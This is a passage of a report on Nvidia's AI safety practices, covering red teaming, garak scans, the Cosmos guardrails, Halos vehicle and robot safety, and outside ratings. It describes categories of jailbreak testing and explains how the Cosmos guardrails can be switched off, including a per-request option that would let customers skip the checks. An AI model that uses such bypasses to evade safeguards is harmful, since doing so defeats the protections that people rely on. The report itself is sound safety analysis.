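It is less clear whether Nvidia pays for reports about its models. The risk assessment doesn't mention a bounty, although Nvidia could offer one without describing it there. The 2023 White House commitments also allow contests and prizes. NVIDIA's *Strength in Numbers* describes how Nvidia offered its NeMo software for testing in August 2023 at the DEF CON hacker conference, where thousands of people attacked models from several companies. But this was a single event, a month before Nvidia signed the commitments.

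Software companies list vulnerabilities in a public catalogue called CVE, which lets customers check whether they are affected. In September 2025, Nvidia's red team published a post titled "Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models". Under that approach, an escape from OpenShell's sandbox belongs in the catalogue but a jailbreak of Nemotron does not. There is a good case for this, since almost every model has jailbreaks and a new version rarely removes them all. But companies that run downloaded copies of Nemotron would need another way to learn about a serious weakness in the model.

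### Security testing and dangerous capabilities

Most security testing checks whether an attacker can turn a system against its owner or users, while dangerous-capability evaluations check whether the system could help its own user cause severe harm. A model that resists every prompt injection might still give expert advice on growing a pathogen, and a very weak model might fail every garak probe but be of no use to a terrorist.

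The malware probe in garak tests whether a model agrees to write malicious code, not whether the code would break into a defended network. The drug scenarios in the agent study likewise measured whether the agent produced the forbidden report, not whether a chemist could follow it. The red team's "harm and abuse" phase doesn't specify a test of how much a model would help with a weapon. Simkin and colleagues do distinguish compliance from capability, since they propose WMDP as a separate test of hazardous knowledge.

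### The claim that garak is a highest-priority check

Simkin and colleagues write that Nvidia uses garak "as a highest-priority assessment of models before release". Derczynski, who heads the garak project, co-wrote the document and so is in a position to know, but is not an independent source.

Outsiders can confirm that Nvidia maintains garak and has the staff to use it, but not whether Nvidia scanned Ultra before release, which probes it used, or what result would have delayed the launch. Nvidia named garak in the 2024 model card for Nemotron-4 340B but not in Ultra's technical report two years later. Anyone with enough hardware can now run garak on Ultra, but the results would not show what Nvidia knew when it released the weights.

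Nvidia could settle much of this with little effort, because garak generates a summary page at the end of every run. The company could publish that page with each model card, along with the garak version and settings, and keep the log of successful attacks private.

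## Guardrails for the Cosmos video models

A robot maker can use Cosmos, Nvidia's family of video world models, to create practice situations, such as a box falling from a warehouse shelf, without risking a real robot or worker. The newest family, Cosmos 3, was first released at the end of May 2026 and has versions with 4, 16 and 64 billion parameters, according to NVIDIA's *Cosmos*. Half of the model, the Generator, produces images, video, sound and robot movements, while the other half, the Reasoner, gives text answers to questions about images and video. Nvidia trained Cosmos 3 partly on records of how people and robots move, which sets it apart from a regular video generator, according to Axios' *Nvidia expands AI push with Cosmos 3 world model* (2026).

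Cosmos 3 can also serve as an ordinary image and video generator. The technical paper *Cosmos 3* (2026) reports that a version specialised for images scored 91.4 in Nvidia's own tests, against 90.9 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro Image. Someone could therefore use it to make sexual images, gore, hateful propaganda or fake footage of a real person. The Cosmos guardrails mainly address these misuses.

### From prompt to finished video

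Nvidia described the original guardrails in *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* (2025). NVIDIA's *cosmos3-nano-reasoner*, a newer system card, adds a rewriting step. The first three steps below happen before the model generates a video, and the last two happen afterwards:

1. A blocklist rejects the whole prompt if it contains an offensive word. The software first reduces each word to its dictionary form, so a plural can't slip past.
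2. A guard model, the defensive version of Aegis, looks for harmful meanings that the blocklist misses.
3. Another model rewrites the prompt as a more detailed description and steers it away from objectionable meanings.
4. A classifier checks each frame of the finished video and blocks the video if it finds an unsafe one.
5. A filter blurs faces.

The guard model is necessary because a blocklist can only match words. NVIDIA's *Cosmos 1.0 Guardrail* gives "A man wearing only socks" as an example of a blocked prompt. None of those words is offensive, so a blocklist that caught this prompt would also reject innocent requests about men or socks.

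The guard model screens for eleven kinds of content: violence, sexual content, criminal planning, weapons, substance abuse, suicide, child sexual abuse, hatred, harassment, threats and profanity. Nvidia treats every other prompt as safe at this stage, and the list does not include deception. For example, a request for a video of brown sludge pouring from a factory into a river contains nothing violent or obscene, but someone could post the video as evidence of a real spill.

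Rewriting can also make a harmless prompt unsafe by adding the wrong detail. Nvidia describes the rewriting step as coming after both text checks, so only the checks on the finished video could catch the problem.

### How the video checks work

The classifier examines each frame separately. SigLIP, an existing image model, converts the frame into a list of numbers that represents its content, and a small neural network uses those numbers to sort the frame into a safe or unsafe class. Nvidia trained the network on frames from its video collection, labelled by another model, and on videos generated with Cosmos to cover rare cases. People labelled some of the data to provide a more reliable standard.

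Blocking a video for a single unsafe frame makes it harder to hide a brief obscene image, but it also multiplies false alarms. Cosmos 3 generates 189 frames by default, or about eight seconds of video. If the classifier wrongly flagged one harmless frame in a thousand and its mistakes were independent, the share of harmless videos it blocked would be:

1 − 0.999^189 ≈ 17%

The real share would be lower at that error rate because neighbouring frames look alike, so the mistakes would cluster in the same videos. Nvidia says it balanced the training data to limit both false alarms and misses, but does not give a rate for either.

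Checking frames separately can miss harm that depends on movement. A hand on someone's shoulder may look the same in a greeting as at the start of a shove. The guardrail also takes only text and video, so it does not check the sound that Cosmos 3 can add.

The face filter uses the RetinaFace detector and pixelates any face larger than 20 × 20 pixels that it identifies with high confidence. An area of 20 × 20 pixels is 0.04% of a 1280 × 720 frame, so the filter should cover nearly every recognisable face the detector finds. It strongly protects against fake videos of real people because it works even if the prompt doesn't name anyone. Most commercial video generators could not use it because their customers want to see faces, but a warehouse robot can usually learn without them.

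Face blurring is more of a problem for self-driving cars because it hides where a pedestrian is looking, which can help predict whether they will step into the road.

### The red teaming

By January 2025, Nvidia's red team had tested more than 10,000 pairs of prompts and videos. Specially trained annotators rated the videos from 1 to 5 for several kinds of harm and marked where the unsafe part began and ended. The team also attacked each part of the guardrail separately. In the system card, NVIDIA divides the tests into four groups:

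- obvious unsafe requests, such as a non-technical user might type;
- prompts modelled on published attacks, some of them from garak or the Aegis data;
- prompts that become unsafe when the software rewrites them;
- harmless prompts that produce an unsafe video by accident.

Nvidia considers accidents the hardest group to test because there is no fixed method for producing them. They matter a great deal for Cosmos because most robotics engineers do not want to make anything harmful.

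Nvidia discloses more about this red teaming than about any for Nemotron 3 Ultra, but it doesn't report how many of the 10,000 attempts produced an unsafe video or how many each check stopped. The system card that Nvidia now displays with Cosmos 3 repeats the 10,000 figure from January 2025, so the figure probably doesn't include tests of the new models. The Cosmos 3 model card, NVIDIA's *Cosmos 3* (2026), mentions red teaming for video, reasoning, sound and robot actions, but gives no numbers. The 2025 technical paper had a full section on guardrails, but the one for Cosmos 3 has none.

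### What Cosmos 3 keeps and changes

Cosmos 3 still uses the guardrail that Nvidia released with Cosmos 1.0, but Nvidia's current descriptions of it are inconsistent.

| Part | January 2025 | Cosmos 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword blocklist | Included | Included |
| Guard model | Aegis, defensive version | Listed in some Nvidia documents but not others |
| Prompt rewriting | Nvidia's own model, partly for safety | Recommended for quality, with a model the user chooses |
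| Frame classifier | Included | Listed on the guardrail's card but not in the instructions for Cosmos 3 |
| Face blurring | Faces above 20 × 20 pixels | Included, but the model card contains a conflicting warning |

The guardrail's card on Hugging Face lists the blocklist, the frame classifier and the face filter, but not Aegis. NVIDIA's own software catalogue lists all four. The Hugging Face card also contains the socks example, which suggests that its list is incomplete.

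It is also unclear whether the frame classifier always runs. Nvidia mentions only prompt screening and face blurring in its instructions for Cosmos 3. The PyPI page for *cosmos-guardrail*, the software package that users install, has a similar description. If the classifier no longer runs, nothing checks the finished video for sexual or violent content.

The change to prompt rewriting may be an improvement. Users now expand the prompt before sending it to Cosmos (Nvidia's example uses Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6), so the guardrail screens the expanded version and can catch anything harmful that the rewriting added.

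The Cosmos instructions describe face blurring as part of the guardrails, but Nvidia warns in the model card that Cosmos will not blur people in images that users supply. A company that uploads footage of its staff should check the output itself.

### Switching the guardrails off

The guardrails are on by default in the Generator. Nvidia describes them as required in its instructions, but also explains there how to switch them off in five software packages, usually with a single setting. Nvidia doesn't include the guardrails in its set-up steps for the Reasoner, which produces only text.

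Keeping the guardrails on can take more effort than switching them off. To download them from Hugging Face, users must request access, accept a licence and share contact information. Hugging Face recorded about 220,500 downloads in a month for the 16-billion-parameter Cosmos 3 model and 474 for the guardrail. The comparison is rough because the two counts may cover different months, Reasoner users don't need the guardrail, and one copy can serve many people. But the gap is large enough to suggest that many users run Cosmos without the guardrail.

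One of the five packages, vLLM-Omni, has an option to turn off the guardrails for an individual request. If a company used it to offer a video service and passed on customers' requests unchanged, any customer could skip the checks. To prevent this, the company would need to remove the option from incoming requests.

Like Nemotron 3 Ultra, Cosmos 3 is under OpenMDW-1.1, so users who switch off the guardrails can keep using the model. The guardrail is still under the 6 January 2025 licence for the first Cosmos models, which ends the rights of users who disable it. On a literal reading, these users may lose the right to use the guardrail but can still use Cosmos 3. However, Nvidia still states in the system card that the older licence covers all Cosmos models.

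If a user switches off all the guardrails, the main remaining protection is the filtering of the training data. Nvidia trained the Generator on 767 million images and 348 million videos. It compared files with databases of known child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images, and used classifiers to find other sexual content, violence and weapons. A model trained on few such images should be worse at producing them. Nvidia acknowledges that some harmful material may remain in the data.

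### Harmless videos with false physics

A video can pass all these checks and still teach a robot something dangerous. Suppose Cosmos generates a video of a robot arm lifting a heavy bottle with a grip that would be too loose in reality. Nothing in the scene is offensive, but a robot trained on many such videos might drop a bottle on someone's foot.

In the 2025 paper, Nvidia reported that objects in generated videos could disappear, contact between objects was often inaccurate, and realistic-looking videos did not always obey gravity. Cosmos 3 has no explicit physics simulator and only approximates physical laws. Nvidia warns in the model card that the model's outputs "should not be treated as physically accurate simulation" and calls for further validation and safety analysis before anyone uses them to control robots or vehicles.

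Content filters can work against physical safety. Self-driving systems need training data that includes accidents, and one of Nvidia's example prompts describes a multi-car pile-up in fog. A video of an injured pedestrian would be useful for the same reason, but a violence filter might block it. A responsible developer could therefore have a good reason to switch the guardrails off.

Nvidia's 2025 tests of physical accuracy were fairly narrow. In one, people checked 157 objects in 20 generated driving videos for impossible events, such as a person and a car merging into one object, and found none. If the objects were independent samples, the true rate could still be as high as about 2%. In another test, Nvidia told the model what path a car should follow and measured how far the video departed from it. The average error was 20.2 cm, but the same measurement gave an error of 13.5 cm on real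 videos, so most of the error seems to come from the measurement. This is a good result for following a path, but it doesn't show whether a collision would look right.

Two outside rankings provide some evidence about Cosmos 3, but neither measures how well the guardrails work. RoboArena, which compares robot-control models, ranked a version of Cosmos 3 first when Nvidia wrote the technical paper. Artificial Analysis ranked other versions as the best open models for generating images from text and videos from images. The RoboArena result is more relevant, because a model with a poor grasp of physics should struggle to control a robot. But a robot can complete more tasks than its rivals and still fail dangerously on the rest.

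Nvidia already has some of what it would need for a physical equivalent of the content filter. It removes physically implausible interactions and unsafe control sequences from the training data, and it lists judging a video's physical plausibility as one of the Reasoner's uses. A developer could use the Reasoner to discard bad videos before training a robot. But the Reasoner and the Generator belong to the same model and may make some of the same physics errors, so a separate physics simulator would be a better check where one is available.

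### Watermarks

A watermark can help people recognise a generated video after it has spread. It can be visible, such as a logo, or invisible, such as a statistical pattern that software can detect. Simkin and colleagues write that Nvidia encourages visible watermarks but leaves downstream developers to add them instead of building them into its foundation models. For invisible watermarks, they point to open-source tools that "may be used" with Nvidia's models. The Cosmos system card describes watermarking as typically the user's responsibility, although Nvidia says it has worked with standards bodies on common methods.

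Most Cosmos videos are meant as training data, and if every video had a logo, a robot might learn to expect the logo in its surroundings. This is a good reason not to put a logo on all of them, but it is a much weaker objection to invisible watermarks, and it hardly applies to the version of Cosmos 3 that specialises in high-quality images.

Nvidia has partly kept its 2023 White House promise on AI-generated media by distributing a detector from the company Hive. Simkin and colleagues describe the detector as a way to find AI-generated material in training data. But without a watermark, a detector has to rely on flaws or patterns in the content, which may become harder to find as generators improve.

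Nvidia could try to build an invisible watermark into the model's decoder, the part that turns its internal representation into pixels. Users would then get the watermark without installing anything. A skilled attacker could probably avoid it by substituting the unmarked decoder from Wan 2.2, another open model that uses the same internal video format as Cosmos 3. The watermark could still mark videos from everyone who didn't replace the decoder.

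A watermark would be harder to avoid on Nvidia's own website, where users can't change the software. Nvidia lists identity checks, monitoring, request limits and human review, but not watermarks, as examples of controls for the Cosmos models it hosts there.

The January 2025 licence provided a different way to trace Cosmos videos, by requiring companies that used them to train another AI model to display "Built on NVIDIA Cosmos" on a website or in the product's documentation. Cosmos 3's licence, OpenMDW-1.1, places no conditions on a model's outputs, so a company can now train a robot on Cosmos 3 videos without telling its customers.

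## Halos: safety engineering for vehicles and robots

A car or robot can hurt someone even if all its training videos were harmless and physically accurate. Engineers deal with this risk partly through functional safety, the practice of making sure that a machine stays safe when one of its parts fails. The main standard for cars is ISO 26262. As NVIDIA applies it, the work goes roughly like this:

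1. List the hazards, such as a car failing to brake for a pedestrian.
2. Give each hazard an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) from A to D. The level depends on how serious the injuries could be, how often the situation comes up and how easily the driver could prevent the harm. D is the strictest.
3. Set a safety goal for each hazard and turn it into requirements for the hardware and software.
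4. Look for ways the design could fail. Some analyses start from a broken part and work out what would follow, while others start from an accident and work back to its causes. Engineers also look for any single cause that could disable both a part and its backup.
5. Test the product, for example by introducing faults on purpose, and keep the evidence for an assessor.

Nvidia organises this work with the V-model, which pairs each design stage with a testing stage. The work takes into account how serious an injury would be, unlike the general risk formula that Simkin and colleagues describe.

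A car's driving model can fail to recognise a pedestrian in a dark coat even when the camera, chip and software all work as designed. ISO 21448 covers this kind of failure, under the name "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), and the newer ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI in road vehicles. Both matter more as carmakers replace hand-written driving rules with learned models, because nobody can find a mistake in a neural network by reading through it.

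### The layers of Halos

In March 2025, Nvidia announced Halos, which it presented as one system combining its existing chips, software, tools and research for vehicle safety. A year later, it added Halos OS, which combines the software layers (NVIDIA, 2026). In the table, a "stack" is a set of programs that together use sensor data to drive a vehicle.

| Layer | Contents | Role in safety |
|---|---|---|
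| Hardware | In-car computer, cameras, radar, lidar | Detects chip faults and backs up one sensor with another |
| Operating system (Halos Core) | The successor to Nvidia's DriveOS | Keeps a failure in one program away from the vehicle's controls |
| Interfaces (Halos SDK) | Standard connections to sensors and the vehicle | Keeps timing predictable, handles errors and records data |
| Driving software | A learned driving model and a conventional safety stack | Lets the conventional stack check or override the model |
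| Simulation and data | Recorded drives, simulators, analysis software | Produces evidence before and after release |
| Inspection Lab | Nvidia's own inspectors | Checks how other companies have used these parts |

### How the layers handle a missed pedestrian

Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a van on a wet night. If a memory error corrupts the camera image, safety mechanisms in the chip should detect it. If the entertainment system fails at the same moment, the operating system should keep the failure from affecting the brakes. If rain obscures the camera's view, radar or lidar may still detect the pedestrian.

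The conventional stack runs alongside the learned model in case the model misjudges the scene even though all the hardware works. It includes rule-based functions such as automatic emergency braking, which NVIDIA calls guardrails for the AI. A "policy and safety evaluator" decides which of the two stacks is active, according to TechDefused, a technology news site. The driver is the last protection in a car with driver assistance (Level 2), while a robotaxi (Level 4) has to reach a safe state by itself.

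The two stacks may not fail independently. They can share sensors, and the conventional one also has to recognise the pedestrian before it can apply a rule to brake for people.

Nvidia can't solve this by making the conventional stack as cautious as possible, because a car that brakes hard on a motorway for a person who isn't there may cause a crash. This resembles over-refusal in a language model, except that both needless braking and failing to brake can injure someone.

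### How much driving is enough

Safety engineers also have to show how often the whole system fails. In *NVIDIA Halos Safety Evaluation Framework*, Topan, Anand and colleagues use a target of at most one fatal failure in 10 million to 100 million hours of driving, about ten times better than human drivers.

If failures occur at random, the chance of seeing none is:

Chance of no failures = e^(−hours driven ÷ average hours between failures)

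For a less serious failure with a target of one in 20,000 hours, 60,000 hours without a failure would support the target with 95% confidence, because a system that only just met it would have a chance of e⁻³, or about 5%, of getting that far. The fatality target would need 30 million to 300 million failure-free hours. A thousand test cars driving day and night would take between 3.4 and 34 years to log those hours, and a major software update could make much of the evidence out of date.

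Nvidia therefore relies heavily on simulation. Its NuRec software reconstructs a recorded street scene, and engineers can then change the car's speed or add a van that hides the pedestrian. Cosmos can add rain or snow. To check the simulator's realism, engineers replay a real drive with the same software and count any difference in the results against the simulator.

Altered scenes can show how the car behaves in rare situations, but they are not a random sample of driving, so Topan and colleagues base their statistical claims on real recordings. They also warn that a good average can hide a risk to one group. Their example, from the safety researcher Philip Koopman, is a car that is safer than human drivers overall but has most of its accidents with pedestrians in high-visibility vests.

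One of Topan and colleagues' illustrative targets allows one camera error that affects a lane change per 10,000 hours. If every such error would otherwise kill someone, the other layers would have to catch 999 of every 1,000, a demanding rate, to limit deaths to one in 10 million hours. Their document explains how Nvidia would prove safety, but it doesn't prove it, because it gives no measured failure rates for any vehicle.

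In October 2026, Nvidia introduced Halos SAFE, which links simulation, road tests and data from customers' vehicles through shared scenarios and targets. Potter reports in *Volvo, Mercedes And VW Turn To Nvidia For European Self-Driving Push* that regulators should be able to trace its evidence to specific tests.

### What outside bodies have certified

Two German testing companies, TÜV SÜD and TÜV Rheinland, have assessed many of Nvidia's vehicle products. The main results that NVIDIA and Topan and colleagues list are:

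| Assessor | Subject | Result |
|---|---|---|
| TÜV SÜD | DriveOS 6.0 | Meets ISO 26262 at ASIL D |
| TÜV SÜD | Core development processes | Meet ISO 26262 at ASIL D |
| TÜV SÜD | Orin, the chip in the car's computer | ASIL D for design faults, ASIL B for random hardware faults |
| TÜV SÜD | Cybersecurity engineering processes | Meet ISO/SAE 21434 |
| TÜV Rheinland | DRIVE AV, Nvidia's driving software | Assessed under UN rules for complex electronic systems |
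| TÜV Rheinland | Level 4 driving system | Completed an assessment of the safety planning and test strategy |

These assessments are real outside scrutiny, and Nvidia reports nothing like them for Nemotron 3 Ultra. But each result applies only to what was assessed. The last row covers plans for a robotaxi system, not the finished system. A certified operating system can run a driving model that misses pedestrians, and none of these results includes a figure for how often that happens.

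### The AI Systems Inspection Lab

Nvidia's Inspection Lab inspects other companies' products, such as a sensor or a robot that uses an Nvidia computer. According to NVIDIA's *Ecosystem Safety for Physical AI*, the lab gives the customer a checklist at the start, holds a series of audits that each end with a list of open problems, and then issues a report and a certificate. In June 2026 it had 43 member companies, 23 of them in robotics.

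The ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB), an American body that checks inspectors and laboratories, accredited Nvidia's Halos inspection lab under ISO/IEC 17020 in January 2025. The accreditation covers the inspectors, not the products they inspect. ANSI's *ANAB Accredits NVIDIA Halos AI Systems Inspection Lab* (2026) describes it as verification that the lab meets international requirements for competence, consistency and impartiality.

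ANAB's *Certificate of Accreditation* (2025) lists what the lab may inspect. For cars, the standards include ISO 26262, ISO 21448, ISO/SAE 21434 and ISO/PAS 8800, along with six UN regulations. In June 2025, ANAB (2025) extended the list to industry, robotics and agriculture. The lab inspects by reviewing documents, and in most areas it compares them with Nvidia's own safety manuals and requirements, which are based on the standards. This is a good way to check whether a company has connected an Nvidia computer correctly, but it wouldn't reveal a mistake in the manuals.

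ANAB classifies the lab as a "Type C (second party) body". ISO/IEC 17020 reserves Type A for inspectors with no stake in the product. A Type C inspector may belong to a company that designs or supplies the items it inspects, as long as the company separates the two activities and no one does both for the same item. Nvidia nevertheless calls the lab's work "independent inspection". The lab is independent of the robot's maker, but Nvidia sells the computer inside the robot and gains when it reaches the market.

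The lab may also help to fix what it inspects. A Chinese news report by 杨, *英伟达发布Halos软件，加速人形机器人商业化安全认证*, describes Nvidia engineers who check a robot before certification and help with engineering changes where necessary. This is useful to the customer, but it makes it more important to keep helpers and inspectors separate.

Products that pass can carry the label "Halos Certified", which a buyer could easily mistake for final certification. Nvidia says final certification by an outside agency "remains a separate assessment". For that assessment, the robot maker takes the lab's certificate to a company such as TÜV Rheinland, TÜV SÜD, UL Solutions, SGS, exida or CertX. Nvidia says all six recognise the lab as part of their process, though some of the statements it quotes are more cautious. TÜV Rheinland expects the lab's reports to provide "valuable insights", and UL Solutions announced that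 it intends to collaborate.

The independence of the process therefore depends on how much the outside agency rechecks. Nvidia's selling point is that the agency can check less, which saves time and money. Those savings give robot makers a reason to choose Nvidia's hardware. In *Halos signals Nvidia's bid to make safety certification the robotics gateway*, Liang (2026) sees this as the strategy behind Halos.

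### Halos for robots

NVIDIA extended Halos to robots on 22 June 2026 (NVIDIA, 2026). Agility, whose humanoid robot Digit works in factories and warehouses, was the first company to adopt it. Many industrial robots work in cages or stop when a person comes near, but a humanoid that hands things to people can't do either. Agility's Pras Velagapudi told reporters that making the robot too weak to hurt anyone would also make it useless.

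Robots come under different standards from vehicles, mainly IEC 61508 and ISO 13849. IGX Thor, Nvidia's computer for robots, has a "safety island", a small processor that has its own power and clock and can keep working if the main processor fails.

Nvidia gives the example of an automated forklift that crawls or stops while loading a trailer because its sensors mistake the walls and cargo for obstacles. Nvidia's solution uses cameras on the building to watch the loading area. When nobody is there and the forklift is inside the trailer, the safety island temporarily switches off the forklift's own safety system. It switches the system back on if a worker enters or if a separate monitor detects that steam or poor light has made the cameras unreliable.

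This makes it more dangerous for the camera system to miss a worker, because the forklift then keeps running without its usual protection. The monitor helps only if it detects a problem with the images. Nvidia's software also forwards an event to the safety island only when it assigns it high confidence. This high threshold prevents needless stops but is risky when the event is a worker walking in. Developers can change this logic, so each site needs its own tests.

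TÜV Rheinland has inspected the forklift's safety concept. At the June launch, it was still inspecting IGX Thor and Halos OS to determine whether they were ready for certification.

### Alpamayo, the open driving model

The first version of Alpamayo, released in January 2026, has 10 billion parameters. It takes in video and writes out its reasoning as it plans a route through the scene. Nvidia released it with a simulator and more than 1,700 hours of driving data, according to Constellation Research's *A look at how Mercedes Benz, Nvidia collaborated on autonomous vehicles*. The written reasoning may help engineers find mistakes, but it doesn't prove that the stated reasons determined the model's actions.

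Converge Digest reported that Nvidia first presented Alpamayo as a large "teacher" for smaller models, which developers would validate before putting them in cars. Nvidia now describes Alpamayo as running in Nvidia's own driving software, paired with the conventional stack. Someone who downloads only the model doesn't get the protection of that stack. But they also need a vehicle, and usually permission to test it on public roads, before the model can hurt anyone, whereas someone who downloads Nemotron needs only a computer.

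### Evidence from the road

The best outside test result so far is for the Mercedes-Benz CLA, the first car with Nvidia's full driving software. Euro NCAP, Europe's independent car-safety programme, tested 49 models in 2025 and gave the CLA the highest overall score. In *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Raises the Bar for Vehicle Safety*, Kani credits the software with part of that success.

Kani runs Nvidia's automotive business. The score also covers how well the car protects people in a crash, so it doesn't isolate Nvidia's contribution, and it applies to a car with a driver. Potter reported in October 2026 that none of the European robotaxi, van and truck projects announced with Nvidia was yet a full commercial service, and that most still needed regulatory approval. Nvidia's figure of 18,600 "engineering years" of vehicle safety work is a measure of effort and can't substitute for a crash rate.

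### Why Nvidia's language models get less

Nvidia follows a much stricter process for vehicles than for Nemotron 3 Ultra:

| | Vehicles | Nemotron 3 Ultra |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable failure rate | Set for each safety requirement | None published |
| Outside safety assessment | TÜV SÜD and TÜV Rheinland | None reported |
| Approval before release | Required for new car models in many countries | Not required |
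| Monitoring after release | Data from customers' cars, with privacy limits | Possible only where Nvidia runs the model |
| Correcting a fault | Remote updates and recalls | A new version, while old copies remain |

The difference comes mainly from the people Nvidia has to satisfy. Carmakers expect their suppliers to follow ISO 26262, though it isn't a law, and UN vehicle regulations are binding in the countries that apply them. A carmaker whose brakes fail can face a recall and lawsuits, so it wants evidence before it buys. Ultra's users get the model free, under a licence that makes them responsible for checking it.

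Another reason, according to ANSI, is that physical AI acts directly on people and infrastructure, while generative AI works mainly in digital environments. This is less convincing for an agent that can make payments or run commands, and a model that helped someone build a weapon could lead to far more deaths than a car.

Some of the methods would not transfer well. Attackers choose their prompts, so 60,000 harmless conversations would prove little about misuse.

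Other parts would transfer easily. Nvidia could decide what result is acceptable before it tests a model, write down its argument that the remaining risk is tolerable, and let outsiders examine the evidence. TÜV Rheinland assessed the safety plan for Nvidia's Level 4 system separately from any finished vehicle. A specialist in biological or cyber risks could review the test plan for Nemotron 4 Super in the same way.

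## How outside observers rate Nvidia

Nvidia's vehicle software has been assessed by outside organizations. The nearest equivalent for its language models is research comparing what AI companies promise and publish. Three such comparisons cover Nvidia and place it in the middle or lower half of the companies compared. Two of the best-known indices of AI companies do not include it.

### Half marks on the White House commitments

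Wang and colleagues turned the eight White House commitments of 2023 into 30 yes-or-no indicators. They applied these to 16 companies, the 15 that signed in 2023 and Apple, which signed in July 2024. They counted only what each company had published itself by the end of 2024. For indicators about a particular model, they judged the company's flagship, which for Nvidia was Nemotron-4 340B.

Nvidia met 15 of the 30 indicators, or 50.0%, one indicator below the mean of 53.3%. OpenAI scored highest at 83.3% and Apple lowest at 13.3%. The eight companies that signed in September 2023, including Nvidia, averaged 44.6%.

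| Commitment | Nvidia | Average | Met | Not met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red teaming | 67% | 35% | Internal testing; external testing | Coverage of all the listed risks |
| Information sharing | 25% | 53% | Membership of a forum | Sharing with companies; sharing with governments; a forum that exchanges information on risks |
| Security of model weights | 0% | 23% | None | Secure storage; programme to detect insider threats; access only for staff who need it |
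| Flaw reports from outsiders | 0% | 34% | None | Bounties, contests or prizes; AI systems in an existing bug bounty |
| Watermarking | 100% | 92% | Audio; images and video; detection tool; work on common standards | None |
| Public reporting | 86% | 64% | Capabilities; limitations; appropriate uses; inappropriate uses; societal risks; adversarial testing | Safety evaluations |
| Research on societal risks | 25% | 55% | AI safety research | Empowered trust and safety teams; privacy; protection of children |
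| Society's greatest challenges | 33% | 35% | Research on health and climate | Education of students and workers; public understanding of AI |

Nvidia scored well on public reporting, level with Google, Amazon and IBM and behind only Anthropic. It lost only the mark for safety evaluations, because it had published safety results for Nemotron-4 340B but none on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks. In red teaming, it lost the mark for coverage because it disclosed too little about the red team's work on CBRN and cyber capabilities.

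Some of the zeros reflect what Nvidia chose to disclose. For example, it sells security services to clients but did not clearly state that it uses them to protect its own models. Other zeros arose because Nvidia was not a member of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for frontier safety. Six of the companies earned two of the information-sharing marks through their membership. Joining would have raised Nvidia's score to 57% without any change in how it tests its models.

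Nvidia received full marks for watermarking by default, because Wang and colleagues gave all four marks to any company whose flagship models produced no audio or images and to which the promise therefore didn't apply. Eight of the 16 companies benefited. Without the watermarking indicators, Nvidia scores 42% and the average company 47%. The default would be harder to defend today, since Nvidia released its first Cosmos video models in January 2025, just after the cut-off, and generally leaves watermarking to their users. But a scorer who looked only at Nvidia's flagship would probably still pick a Nemotron language model and award full marks.

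Nvidia's mark for external testing is also generous. It is based on the hacker event of August 2023, ten months before Nvidia released Nemotron-4 340B, so participants couldn't have tested that model. IBM worked with an outside company to red-team its Granite model but got no mark, because it didn't explain how the testing worked.

Judgements like these explain why the two people who scored every company initially disagreed on 117 of the 480 marks, or about seven per company. The whole team settled these disagreements by discussion. A one-mark difference from the average therefore means very little. The zeros for weight security and flaw reporting are more informative because they don't depend on a single judgement call.

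The study is also out of date. Ultra would probably lose the mark its predecessor earned for adversarial testing, because Nvidia published no red-teaming results in the model's technical report or subcards. However, Nvidia has since published its Frontier AI Risk Assessment, which might earn it a mark or two elsewhere.

### SaferAI's score for the framework

Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a risk-management non-profit, graded that document and eleven others like it in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025). They based their 65 criteria on how industries such as aviation and nuclear power manage risk. A framework scores 0% on a criterion it never mentions and 100% if nobody could reasonably ask for more. The criteria fall into four equally weighted parts.

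In the table, the "peer ceiling" is what a company would score if it copied the best existing framework on every criterion.

| Part | Nvidia | Median | Best company | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 14% | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 11% | 17% | OpenAI, 28% | 28% |
| Risk treatment | 14% | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% |
| Risk governance | 23% | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% |
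| Overall | 16% | 18% | Anthropic, 34% | 51% |

Nvidia shares eighth place with xAI. On SaferAI's scale, 10% means a bare mention and 25% means partial treatment with few details, so Nvidia's average falls between them. Scores are low across the field, and Nvidia's position two points below the median is not a meaningful difference because the scores depend on judgement. More importantly, Nvidia could triple its score by adopting only commitments that other AI companies have already made.

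The reasons for the low marks differ by part:

- Risk identification: Nvidia names its main hazards but gives little or no reason for leaving others out. It says it may test for "emerging risks", without a process for finding kinds of risk that nobody has listed yet. No other company has such a process either.
- Risk analysis: SaferAI wants a company to state the most risk it will accept, then link that limit to test results and to the protections each result requires. Nvidia scored below 10% on stating a limit, and its framework has no capability thresholds to link it to.
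- Risk treatment: only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42 mention any outside check on whether their protections are good enough, and all three do so weakly. Nvidia doesn't mention one.
- Risk governance: Nvidia came fifth of the twelve, ahead of Meta and Google DeepMind. Its approval levels and separate risk-management teams probably account for much of this. Like every company except Anthropic, it documents nothing close to a dedicated executive risk officer.

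Stelling and colleagues describe Nvidia's formula for scoring hazards as "sophisticated", but note that it doesn't seem connected to any specific harm scenario. "Sophisticated" is too generous, because the formula ignores how many people a hazard would affect. SaferAI's method checks whether a framework describes a process, not whether the process works, so it isn't designed to catch this flaw, and a company can gain marks for a detailed but faulty method.

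Another limit is that SaferAI read only the frameworks. Nvidia's model cards, research papers and accounts of its red team earned no credit unless the framework contained the same commitment. This is sensible because a paper may describe an experiment that the company later dropped, while a framework is supposed to bind the company from one model to the next. But it lowers the score of a company that publishes many tools but makes few commitments.

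Another objection is that the standard comes from industries with decades of experience, and that nobody knows how to calculate the risk from a language model as engineers do for a reactor. Stelling and colleagues accept that their criteria are aspirational. But this objection is weaker for Nvidia than for most AI companies, because its vehicle engineers already work to such standards.

SaferAI is not entirely independent of the companies it ranks, since the study discloses that it helped G42 write the framework that came third. Nvidia also knew of SaferAI's approach, because Simkin and colleagues cite an earlier framework for rating AI developers by Siméon Campos, who co-wrote the 2025 study. SaferAI last updated its company ratings in July 2026, so Nvidia's 16% in the study may not be its current score.

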